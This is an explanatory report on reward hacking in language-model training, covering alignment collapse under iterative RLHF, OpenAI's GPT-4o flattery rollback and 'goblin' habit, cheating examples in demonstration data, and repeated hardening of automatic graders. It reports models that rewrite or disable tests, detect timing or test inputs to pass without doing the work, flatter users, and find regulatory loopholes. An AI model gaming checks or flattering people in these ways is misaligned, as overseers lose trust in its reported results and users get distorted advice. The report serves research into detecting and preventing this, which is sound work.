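Frequent retraining has its own risk. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its judge may adapt to each other until they settle on a new, better-hidden form of reward hacking. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes mathematically how retraining can go wrong. The policy produces the outputs that raters judge, so it also determines what the next reward model's training data covers and leaves out.

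They describe this as a leader–follower game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy is the leader because it chooses which outputs to produce. The reward model is the follower, which fits itself to the judgments of those outputs. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, φ* for the reward model's parameters after refitting, and J for the policy's objective, the average score minus the KL penalty. A small change in the policy affects J in two ways:

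$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi^*}\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first term is the effect on the score under the current reward model. The second, which Gauthier and colleagues call *parameter steering*, is the effect of the policy's outputs on the future reward model and, through it, on future scores. Ordinary training leaves out the second term and treats the reward model as fixed.

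A policy trained in this way moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. The next reward model then learns mainly from that kind of output. It may correct that error, but by then the policy has moved on to other outputs that the data hardly cover. A small reward model may also be unable to fit the new judgments without making its scores less accurate elsewhere. The researchers use the term *alignment collapse* for when this cycle repeats and true quality falls even though every new label is accurate.

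Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, adds an approximation of the missing term to the score. In the simplest case, the correction for an output y is proportional to

$$-\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(y) \rVert^2$$

where r is the reward model's score and U is true quality. The last factor measures how strongly training on y would change its own score. Outputs that the judge overrates get a penalty, and underrated outputs get a bonus. Since true quality is normally unknown, a second version estimates the error from the reward model's two most recent updates. If the judge has just lowered its score for a kind of answer, it was probably overrating it.

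Both versions rely on the judgments used for refitting. If raters also overrate an answer, refitting raises its score, and the correction then favours that answer. Either version can therefore be used to anticipate the reward model's mistakes, but not the raters'.

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation where the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space and true quality has a single peak. The reward model was a tiny neural network with two layers of 32 units, and it kept only the latest 50 examples. Under ordinary iterated training, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away. With the correction, which in this test used true quality, the policy reached the peak and stayed there.

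They then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model for 500 steps. At each step, it wrote eight short answers to a prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. A frozen language model supplied the preferences for updating the reward model. Another model compared the finished policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The policy corrected with the simulated rater's true preferences beat the ordinary one in 63.2% of comparisons, not counting ties. The version that had to estimate the error won 54.6%.

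The 63.2% partly reflects extra information, because this version, unlike the ordinary one, consulted the simulated rater when choosing which answer to learn from. The second version is the fairer test, and its advantage was small, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The comparison covered only finished models, so it doesn't show that the ordinary one had collapsed.

### Why retraining helps in some cases and fails in others

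These results seem to contradict the steady improvement that Wolf and colleagues found, but further tests by Gauthier and colleagues largely explain the difference. Enlarging the reward model's layers from 32 units to 256 almost eliminated the collapse. Increasing its memory from 1 example to 500 didn't reliably help, but keeping the entire history brought the policy close to the peak. Collapse is therefore most likely when the reward model is too simple for the task or soon loses what it learned about earlier outputs. In the language-model test, the researchers trained only the final layer of the reward model, which may have made it too simple for the task.

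Wolf and colleagues' best runs avoided both conditions by using a complete language model as the judge and keeping every comparison. Restarting the policy probably helped too, since even their reward models trained on only the latest round improved. The data included exploits from the previous round, but the new policy didn't start with them.

However, keeping old data may not be enough to help a policy recover if it continues from round to round. In Wolf and colleagues' failed runs, the reward model learned from a sample of all earlier rounds, and the policy still did not recover. In the ten-dimensional simulation, a continuing policy succeeded once the judge had a full history. But that policy was a single point that training could move in any direction, whereas a language model that has stopped producing good answers gives training little to reinforce.

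Repeated retraining also has no general guarantee of convergence. Wolf and colleagues point out that the known proof requires a small change in the reward model to cause only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition, because a slightly higher score for one kind of answer can make the policy switch to it almost entirely.

Both studies also used a simulated rater whose standard never changed, so the old judgments were still correct and keeping them only added computing time. The choice is harder for a developer who retrains because the old ratings were wrong. If the developer keeps the old comparisons, they may outweigh the better new ones, as in the chatbot example. Discarding them would remove the mistake, but the reward model would then learn only from recent comparisons, which made collapse likely.

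The safer option is to keep the old outputs and judge them again by the new standard. At the rate used above, this takes about 38 hours for 1,000 comparisons. If the developer knows which comparisons the fault affected, raters need to judge only those again.

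## Two faults in ChatGPT: flattery and goblins

The simulated raters in those experiments kept to one standard, whereas developers of commercial chatbots keep adding and dropping reward signals and changing how much each one counts. OpenAI has published accounts of two faults that came from its reward signals. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and by that November the chatbot was mentioning goblins unusually often. In both accounts, the company is reporting on its own mistakes. They include dates and probable causes, but not the hours of work involved.

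### The update of April 2025

The flattery came with an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The updated model praised people too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

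A change in the signals' weights can do this even if every judge keeps the same standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's answers are 70% careful and 30% flattering. The primary signal scores careful answers 2 points higher, and the thumbs signal scores flattering ones 2 points higher. With β = 1 and the same formula as before, training on the primary signal alone reduces flattery to about 5%. If the thumbs signal gets a quarter of the weight, flattery ends at 14%. With half the weight it stays at 30%, and with three quarters it reaches 54%. Turning the weight back down takes almost no human time, because nobody has to write or compare answers. But the developers have to notice that flattery has increased and then do another training run.

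OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday, April 28, they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new problems. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

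### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automatic tests of the update's behaviour had generally gone well, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. The company did have researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

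The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval. OpenAI also concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The harm from bad encouragement may not appear until weeks after a user has given the answer a thumbs-up.

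The expert testers' unease was the best warning available before the release, and acting on it would have spared users the fault. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also added tests for flattery to its release process and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers.

### Withdrawing a model and correcting its training

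Restoring the old version protected users quickly, but it didn't teach any model to flatter less. The old model kept whatever flattery it already had, and users lost the update's improvements along with its fault. A rollback also requires an acceptable earlier version.

Changing the system prompt is even quicker, but it affects a model's outputs less than further training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It can also make a model overcorrect. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models with an ordinary system prompt and with one that told them to prioritise accuracy. The second prompt reduced flattery in all eight, but it also made them all fail more often in conversations that test for excessive correction, which the paper calls the paternalism trap. GPT-6-Astra's failure rate in those conversations rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. About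 half of the new failures were severe.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that it had changed its training to reduce flattery. It scored the model's answers for flattery in conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward signal, so the correction came from ratings rather than demonstrations. On OpenAI's flattery test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, flattery was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

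GPT-5 appeared just over three months after the rollback. That is only an upper limit on how long the correction took, because GPT-5 was a new model with many other changes, and OpenAI is unlikely to have scheduled its release around flattery. How much flattery remained is also uncertain, because the developers trained the model to lower a flattery score and then reported flattery scores. If the scoring missed some subtle kind of flattery, training would not have discouraged it, and the tests might not have counted it either.

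An outside study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), supports the direction of the change. It covered 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in which another model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific ideas. Two research assistants graded every reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

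The same study shows how unreliable such measurements can be. Researchers usually test models through the API, the connection that software developers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour there as in the chat interface, even though OpenAI offers that API version specifically for evaluating the chat model. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. The two graders also agreed only moderately about individual behaviours. A developer or auditor who measures a correction once, through one interface, may therefore get a figure that doesn't describe what users see a few weeks later.

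OpenAI made another correction that autumn, aimed at conversations with people in distress. After working with more than 170 mental health experts, it updated GPT-5 on October 3. It reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards than with the version from August 15, seven weeks earlier.

Progress since then has been uneven. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured whether a model's first answer gives more considerations for or against what the user is already inclined to do. It found no significant trend since 2024 across many companies' models, including those in leading chat products in September 2026. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average flattery score of Google's Gemini models rose slightly, from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. These studies define flattery differently from OpenAI, so they don't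 contradict its figures, but they suggest that a reduction in one company's model, on one measure, is weak evidence that the problem is going away.

### Flattery that comes from demonstrations

The thumbs signal may explain why flattery rose in April 2025, but not why GPT-4o flattered people before and after the update. Researchers have usually attributed flattery to training on human preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three open model families whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured three behaviours: repeating the user's opinions, protecting the user's self-image when giving advice, and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects.

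After demonstration training, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they were after training on comparisons. Comparisons raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Demonstration training had a larger effect. It raised agreement with the user on the opinion test from 71–72% after pretraining to 80–92%, and scores on the advice test from 41–53% to 75–84%. Demonstrations did make the models less likely to give up correct answers, the third behaviour.

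In the OLMo 3 model family, agreement with the user's opinions rose from 82% to 94% during a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers with checkable solutions. That reward had no obvious connection to opinions, so the rise may be another case of rating training affecting behaviour that nobody meant to change, although a single model is weak evidence.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish two behaviours in 13 models from five families. The first, deferring to claims in the prompt, was already present in every pretrained model. The second, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every model with further training. Yang and colleagues, however, found high rates of the second behaviour in pretrained models. Pretrained models aren't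 trained to hold conversations, and Yang and colleagues had to discard outputs in which a model invented its own questions, so the result probably depends on how researchers set up the exchange.

Yang and colleagues studied small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had trained them directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, so ChatGPT may differ. But if ChatGPT's flattery also comes partly from demonstrations, removing the thumbs signal would only return the flattery to the level the model learned by copying them. A new reward could still reduce it further, as OpenAI's flattery score apparently did in GPT-5, while better demonstrations would give the model less to unlearn.

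### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI could trace the second fault from the ratings into the demonstrations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and the models kept mentioning the creatures.

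The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and a second investigation found that mentions of the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt that instructed the model to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response elsewhere.

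The system prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. Using its coding agent, Codex, the company compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The developers had wanted to encourage playful language, and the signal ended up rewarding creatures as a sign of it. Baldo and colleagues' creative-writing model similarly learned to put "galactic" into almost every story.

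OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of goblins rose in Nerdy responses during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. The same network produces both kinds of response, and rewarding a style in one setting can make it more likely in others.

The habit could also spread through demonstration training, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples. If rewarded outputs contain a verbal habit, some of those examples will too, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to repeat it. OpenAI searched the demonstration data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

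### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

In March 2026, about four months after first measuring the problem, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered examples containing creature words out of its training data. The repair sounds simple, so the delay came mainly from OpenAI's decision in November not to pursue the problem and from the time needed to find the cause. Flattery caused immediate complaints, and OpenAI acted within days, whereas a single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless and could even be charming.

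After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins and gremlins quickly dropped. Like the rollback of GPT-4o, this withdrew the setting where the fault was worst but didn't correct the model. A third of the goblin mentions had come from responses that didn't use Nerdy.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on April 23, more than a month after retiring Nerdy. Its employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and they added an instruction that suppressed the habit but didn't remove it from the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction never to mention such creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI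 also published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without the instruction.

How long the correction took to reach users depended on when training runs started, because a correction made in March could reach them only through a model trained or retrained after March. OpenAI could presumably have repeated the later stages of GPT-5.5's training with clean data, but that would have been a lot of work to remove some metaphors. Rolling back to a model without the habit would have undone several generations of improvement, because the habit went back at least to GPT-5.1. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair, so it doesn't show how much of the habit remained.

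### An error to fix in two places

Once developers reuse a model's outputs as demonstrations, an error in the ratings becomes an error in the demonstrations too, and correcting the reward no longer removes it. In an invented example, 1% of a model's answers contain a goblin, and the reward scores those answers 1 point higher than the others. With β = 1, rating training raises the share to 2.7%. The next model learns only from the first one's answers and reproduces that share, and the same rating training then raises it to 6.9%. A third model made the same way reaches 16.9%. The table shows the share in a fourth model, depending on what the developers fix first.

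| Correction before training the fourth model | Answers with a goblin |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Remove the faulty reward only | 16.9% |
| Filter the examples back to 1% only | 2.7% |
| Do both | 1% |

Removing the reward stops the growth but leaves the habit at its existing level, because the fourth model copies the third. Filtering the examples looks almost as good as doing both, but if the faulty reward remains and the developers don't filter again, the share climbs back to 16.9% within two more generations. Real training mixes examples from many sources, so the growth would usually be slower. When developers pool old and new demonstrations, as in the earlier chatbot example, contaminated outputs can also stay in the training data long after the model that wrote them is retired.

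A faulty reward is in one place, so developers can remove or rewrite it once they have found it, but the outputs it encouraged may be scattered among a very large number of examples. Goblins were easy to search for because the fault was a word, though someone still had to work out that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Flattery is harder to filter because it depends on context, and an error in a computer program may go unnoticed until someone runs the program on the right input.

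### Exploits among the demonstrations

In programming, rewarded errors can enter demonstrations even without a strange reward signal like Nerdy's. Developers commonly have a strong model attempt many tasks, keep the attempts that pass the tests, and train another model to copy them. The tests act as a grader, so any attempt that passes by exploiting them becomes a demonstration.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a few such examples. In their tasks, a model has to combine given numbers into a target number. It receives one file for its answer and another with the test. It can edit both, so it can either solve the problem or cheat, for instance by rewriting the test to pass every answer. The true answer is easy to check, so the researchers always knew which the model had done. OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 attempts, of which 15,599 passed.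 About 1.2% of the passing attempts, or fewer than 200, were cheats that o4-mini had come up with unprompted.

The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, using the test result as the main reward. Only two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not cheated, trained them on the 15,599 examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then cheated in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose its most probable output. Qwen3-8B also cheated heavily, two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

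Immediately after demonstration training, all of these models cheated at a rate close to zero, so a developer testing them then would have found almost nothing wrong. The exploits became a serious problem only when reinforcement learning rewarded them, typically within 100 steps. The demonstrations also seem to have determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the test, whereas a model that had learned to cheat by itself changed the target number.

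Khalifa and colleagues then removed every exploit from the examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again with the same flawed grader. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. Cleaning the demonstrations was enough in this case. It wouldn't protect the two models that found a loophole without any demonstrations, and a model that didn't find one in this experiment might with longer training. For such models, the developer also has to fix the grader.

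The cleaning was easy because a short program could recognise every exploit. In real software, it is harder to tell whether a repair that passes the tests is right. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 5,016 records of an agent repairing software, all of which had passed their tests and been used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B. Rajan took 873 of the repairs whose code differed from the true fix and ran each alongside that fix. The two behaved differently on some input in 60.7% of cases, and on an input described in the original bug report in 19.4%.

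An AI reviewer judged 60 of the 873 repairs (6.9%) to be wrong. It considered most of the other differences on described inputs harmless, such as a change in formatting. Sometimes the agent's repair followed the bug report more closely than the official fix did. A second AI reviewer was stricter, and 10.5% of the repairs were judged wrong by at least one of the two. No person checked the verdicts. The clearest exploits include a repair with a special rule for the exact position in a data structure that the test checks, and one that detected the test's random numbers and looked up the expected answers in a table the agent had written.

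Two other public collections had lower rates. In demonstrations from R2E-Gym, 16.7% of the repairs that Rajan ran behaved differently from the true fix on an input in the bug report, and the reviewer judged 5.4% wrong. In a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, 2.3% were wrong. However, Rajan used stricter rules for that sample and describes the figure as a lower bound.

These shares are higher than the 1.2% that led to widespread cheating in *Countdown-Code*, but the comparison is loose. Many of Rajan's wrong repairs are probably incomplete rather than attempts to game the tests, and he didn't train a model on them to measure their effect. Still, his results show that copying only successful attempts doesn't guarantee good demonstrations. The search took little human time, and checking the first collection's repairs against their true fixes cost about $46 in model calls. However, it required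 a true fix for every task, which developers often lack when they collect demonstrations in real use.

Some developers now check a model's outputs for exploits before reusing them as training data. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a technical report on a model that works in a computer's command line, says reward hacking can contaminate demonstration data as well as mislead reinforcement learning. The developers use fixed rules and AI judges to check the recorded commands, tool outputs and submitted solutions, and they exclude confirmed exploits from training. They also use the cases they catch to tighten the restrictions on later attempts, which can make further exploits harder.

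## Repairing automatic graders again and again

IQuest Research tightens its restrictions when it catches a model cheating, and other developers look for weaknesses before training begins. In both cases the repaired grader may have further weaknesses, and training on ratings will reward the model for finding them. Graders are easy to correct, but that advantage shrinks if each repair only exposes another exploit.

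### How developers defend their graders

Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives a detailed account of repairing automatic graders. The Chinese electronics company trained two language models with reinforcement learning. Many of the tasks involved fixing software, and tests graded the results. In early experiments, the models sometimes earned the reward by finding a published fix instead of working one out. The engineers therefore removed leftover files that gave away answers, deleted the later history of each project and restricted network access.

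The engineers then had another AI agent try to cheat. It started from known exploits and found many others that neither the training runs nor the clean-up had revealed. They closed these and ran the agent again. The rechecks kept exposing more weaknesses, so the engineers continued until the agent could no longer cheat on any task.

That agent could then no longer cheat the graders, but a policy that was still improving might. Xiaomi kept auditing recorded attempts and repairing the tasks during training. An AI grader also set the reward to zero whenever it confirmed cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both models. Each training step had about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be 500 per step, and the figure excludes any cheating the AI grader missed.

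Xiaomi used demonstrations against the same fault. It turned recorded instances of cheating into examples in which the model identifies its faulty reasoning, revises it and continues honestly. It added these examples to an earlier stage of training. The company reports that this improved the model's behaviour, but gives no figure.

Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes many of the same defences. For software tasks, the company ran the tests in a separate environment, removed answers from the project files, and had an AI judge give zero reward to successful hacks. It also had an agent try to hack its command-line tasks, and discarded any task the agent hacked instead of repairing the grader. Discarding a task takes less work, but the policy can no longer learn from it.

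*Maco-RL* (2026) shows how much cheating can enter training before developers find the leaks. In one early run, models exploited exposed solutions in 12.33% of their attempts at a set of programming tasks. The share was 42.84% among attempts that earned a reward, so training was reinforcing the cheating. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files. They separately fixed an AI grader whose leniency toward invalid commands had contributed to repeated collapses in the reward. Training then remained stable from step 170 to 270.

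### Weaker models against stronger ones

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured what each stage of repair achieves. They first told three leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the graders' code, and the models succeeded on 409 (22%). Many of these tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, so a patch for one left others open. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), on an earlier version of the method, reports that the same kinds of exploit recur across tasks and that every new generation of models brings new ones.

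The researchers wanted to know whether today's models could prepare graders for stronger ones. Their system begins by moving the grader into a separate environment, where it receives only the files on an approved list. It then repeats four steps:

1. An attacking model reads the grader's code and gets three tries at earning full marks without doing the task. A judge checks whether a successful attempt was really a cheat.
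2. A fixing model studies the attack and changes the grader, the list of approved files or the environment in which the agent works.
3. The repair goes through three checks. A reviewer makes sure that the task still requires the same work. Known honest solutions must still pass. A model that has seen neither the grader nor a solution must also be able to solve the task.
4. If the repair fails a check, the fixer gets the reasons and tries again. If it passes, the attacker starts on the new version.

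The loop runs for up to 15 rounds and can stop earlier if the attacker fails. GPT-5.6-Luna played both attacker and fixer on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a widely used set of command-line problems. Stronger models from outside the loop then attacked the finished graders. The table shows the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as percentages of attempts. Opus was told to cheat in all the attack tests, but it could read the grader's code only in the tests in the last column.

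| State of the grader | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks, code hidden | Successful attacks, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Separated, no repairs yet | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 72.9 |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5 | 12.7 | 67.0 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

When Opus couldn't see the code, separating the grader accounted for about 40 of the 58 points of improvement. The first five rounds of repairs added most of the rest, and the last ten added only one point. Separation hardly helped against an attacker who could read the code, so nearly all of the improvement there came from the repairs, and it continued to the end but slowed. At the pace of the last five rounds, getting from 63.1% to zero would take about 80 more rounds, and the pace would probably keep falling.

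The loop depended on giving the weaker attacker the advantage of seeing the grader's code. When the researchers hid the code from that attacker, Opus, which could see the code, still exploited the finished graders in 91.2% of attempts.

With the code hidden, Opus's success also fell on two other collections, but by different amounts. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, it fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. On KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, it fell from 93.1% to zero, mostly because of separation. With the code visible, Opus still succeeded in 74.2% of attempts on SETA and 81.1% on KernelBench. Across all three collections, Opus had originally hacked 295 of 310 tasks without seeing the code. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of those tasks.

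Even a low rate of successful attacks can be a problem in training, because the policy gets many attempts and learns from them. Suppose an exploit turns up in 1% of attempts, and a policy makes 16 attempts each time it is given the task, as Xiaomi's models did. The chance that it has found the exploit is about 15% after the first time and 99% after the thirtieth. Reinforcement learning can then make the exploit common. But a policy in training usually isn't told to cheat, so it may try exploits much less often than Opus did. Zeng and colleagues didn't train any models on the repaired graders, so they couldn't measure which effect is larger.

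### One repair or fifteen

In tests by Zeng and colleagues, a single repair based on many attacks protected graders less than the full loop did. They stored up to 15 successful attacks on each separated grader before the fixer made its repair. With the code visible, Opus then hacked these graders in 83.3% of attempts when the repair had to pass the checks and 72.5% when it didn't, compared with 63.1% after the full loop.

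The stored attacks all exploited the original grader, so they couldn't reveal weaknesses that an attacker would look for only after the easier ones were fixed. In one task, an agent had to fix an astronomy program. Both the single repair and the loop added tests that the agent couldn't replace, but the single repair left those tests relying on a component that submitted code could alter. In the loop, the attacker targeted that component next, so the fixer had to remove the weakness. Opus later succeeded in all three attacks on the grader with the single repair and in none of three on the grader from the loop.

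Part of the difference comes from computing power. The full loop cost about $1.45 per task in recorded model fees, compared with $0.24 for the stored attacks and single repair. But after two rounds, Opus's success had already fallen to 76.8%, below the 83.3% for the single repair with checks. Responding to each repair therefore seems to help beyond the effect of the extra computing power.

Once built, the repair process takes almost no human time. Repairing 10,000 tasks at $1.45 each would cost about $14,500, whereas Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models. Repeating the repairs is therefore affordable, and the weaknesses that remain are a bigger concern than the cost.

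A KernelBench task shows that exploits can remain after the loop has rated a grader as robust. The grader had to check that a program's answers were right and measure how fast it ran. Early attacks interfered with the reference answers. Once the fixer had protected those answers, the attacker wrote programs that behaved differently when the grader was timing them. The fifth repair stopped this, and after the attacker failed three times, the loop rated the grader as robust. Opus, a stronger attacker, then found a way to do the work where the timer didn't measure it.

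The 102 Terminal Bench tasks were ones that Luna could both solve and hack, so they don't show how common these weaknesses are in general. They may also be easier to repair than tasks beyond the fixer's ability.

### Repairs that reject honest work

A grader that fails every submission can't be exploited, so a low rate of successful attacks means little unless we also know how often honest work passes. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three checks from the loop, attacks on the finished graders succeeded slightly less often, at 57.5% instead of 63.1%. But honest attempts by Opus passed only 71.2% of the time, compared with 91.2% with the checks. Most of the damage appeared within two rounds.

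The checks overlap. Leaving out only the test on known solutions reduced honest success by 3.6 points, while leaving out either of the other two checks didn't reduce it. But the attempt by a fresh model sometimes caught errors that the known solutions missed. In an image classification task, a repaired grader accepted all 11 known solutions but rejected a valid program from the fresh model because it needed a file missing from the approved list. The fixer added the file to the list and kept the protection against the exploit.

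If a mistaken repair like this reaches training, a correct solution gets no more reward than a failed one, and the policy learns to avoid a method that works. This may also be harder to notice than cheating, because the policy's score falls and the task looks difficult.

Even with all the checks, repairs sometimes lowered the rate of honest success. On SETA, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved tasks honestly in 92.5% of attempts before the repairs and 84.5% afterwards. A sample of known solutions can't represent every acceptable one, a difficulty in writing graders that *Judging Is Not Enumerating* describes. Reflection AI found a simple case in mathematics, where its grader rejected correct answers because of their notation. The developers changed the grader to accept more notations and fixed errors that had let it accept wrong answers.

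Attackers can also cause mistaken repairs to the grader. Rajan asked a model to write incorrect fixes that would pass a project's tests. When the model couldn't see the true fix, 28 of the 91 supposed exploits turned out to be the true fix. A test written to block those would have blocked the right answer. Rajan's repair loop therefore runs every new test on the true fix before using it. This ensures that the new tests accept at least one correct solution, if the developers have one.

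### Seventy-two systems of rules

Zeng and colleagues' attackers didn't learn from one round to the next, whereas a policy in training does. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) kept training a policy while its list of prohibited actions grew. Their test collection, SocioHack, has 72 simulated systems of rules in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two are based on real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds.

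Each round of training works as follows:

1. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules, the way points are awarded and the current prohibitions. It writes a group of plans for earning points.
2. Any plan that breaks a prohibition gets zero reward.
3. A second model works out what would happen under each remaining plan and calculates its points.
4. The system ranks these plans against each other and adds a bonus for beating the best score so far. The policy trains on the resulting rewards.
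5. For each loophole that succeeded, the system writes a new prohibition and adds it to the list.

In the standard ten-round runs, the policy rediscovered 61.25% of the historical loopholes, although it was not told to look for any. This figure comes from an AI judge that compared the policy's plans with the amendments that had closed those loopholes.

Training explains only part of the result. The untrained model found 53.75% when it wrote the same total number of plans in one go. It had presumably read about some of these loopholes, since all of them are publicly documented. A broad plan can also raise the percentage quickly by matching several amendments at once. One plan for cheap air travel matched nine of the ten for that system.

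The scoring already deducted points for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, and Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20. Higher penalties delayed the first loophole, but the share eventually found stayed about the same. This is probably because a good loophole avoids the penalized outcome, so there is no deduction to multiply.

The KL penalty, which keeps a policy near its starting point, did no better. In three of the systems, the policy found 70% of the historical loopholes on average without the penalty and between 67% and 73% with it, depending on the penalty's strength. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3 had the largest effect, but the policy still found 57% of the loopholes.

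Penalties can work when they cover the exploit itself. In the number puzzles where models learned to cheat from a few bad demonstrations, Khalifa and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount whenever they detected cheating. Cheating fell below 20%, and honest performance recovered and kept improving. They could do this because a short program detected every cheat. By contrast, SocioHack's larger deductions applied only to outcomes that someone had thought to penalise in advance.

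### A hundred rounds of prohibitions

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the systems based on real regulations. The policy kept finding loopholes until the end. It found 65 in airline tickets, 64 in drug patents, 46 in government purchasing, 32 in credit cards and 12 in the salary rules of American professional basketball.

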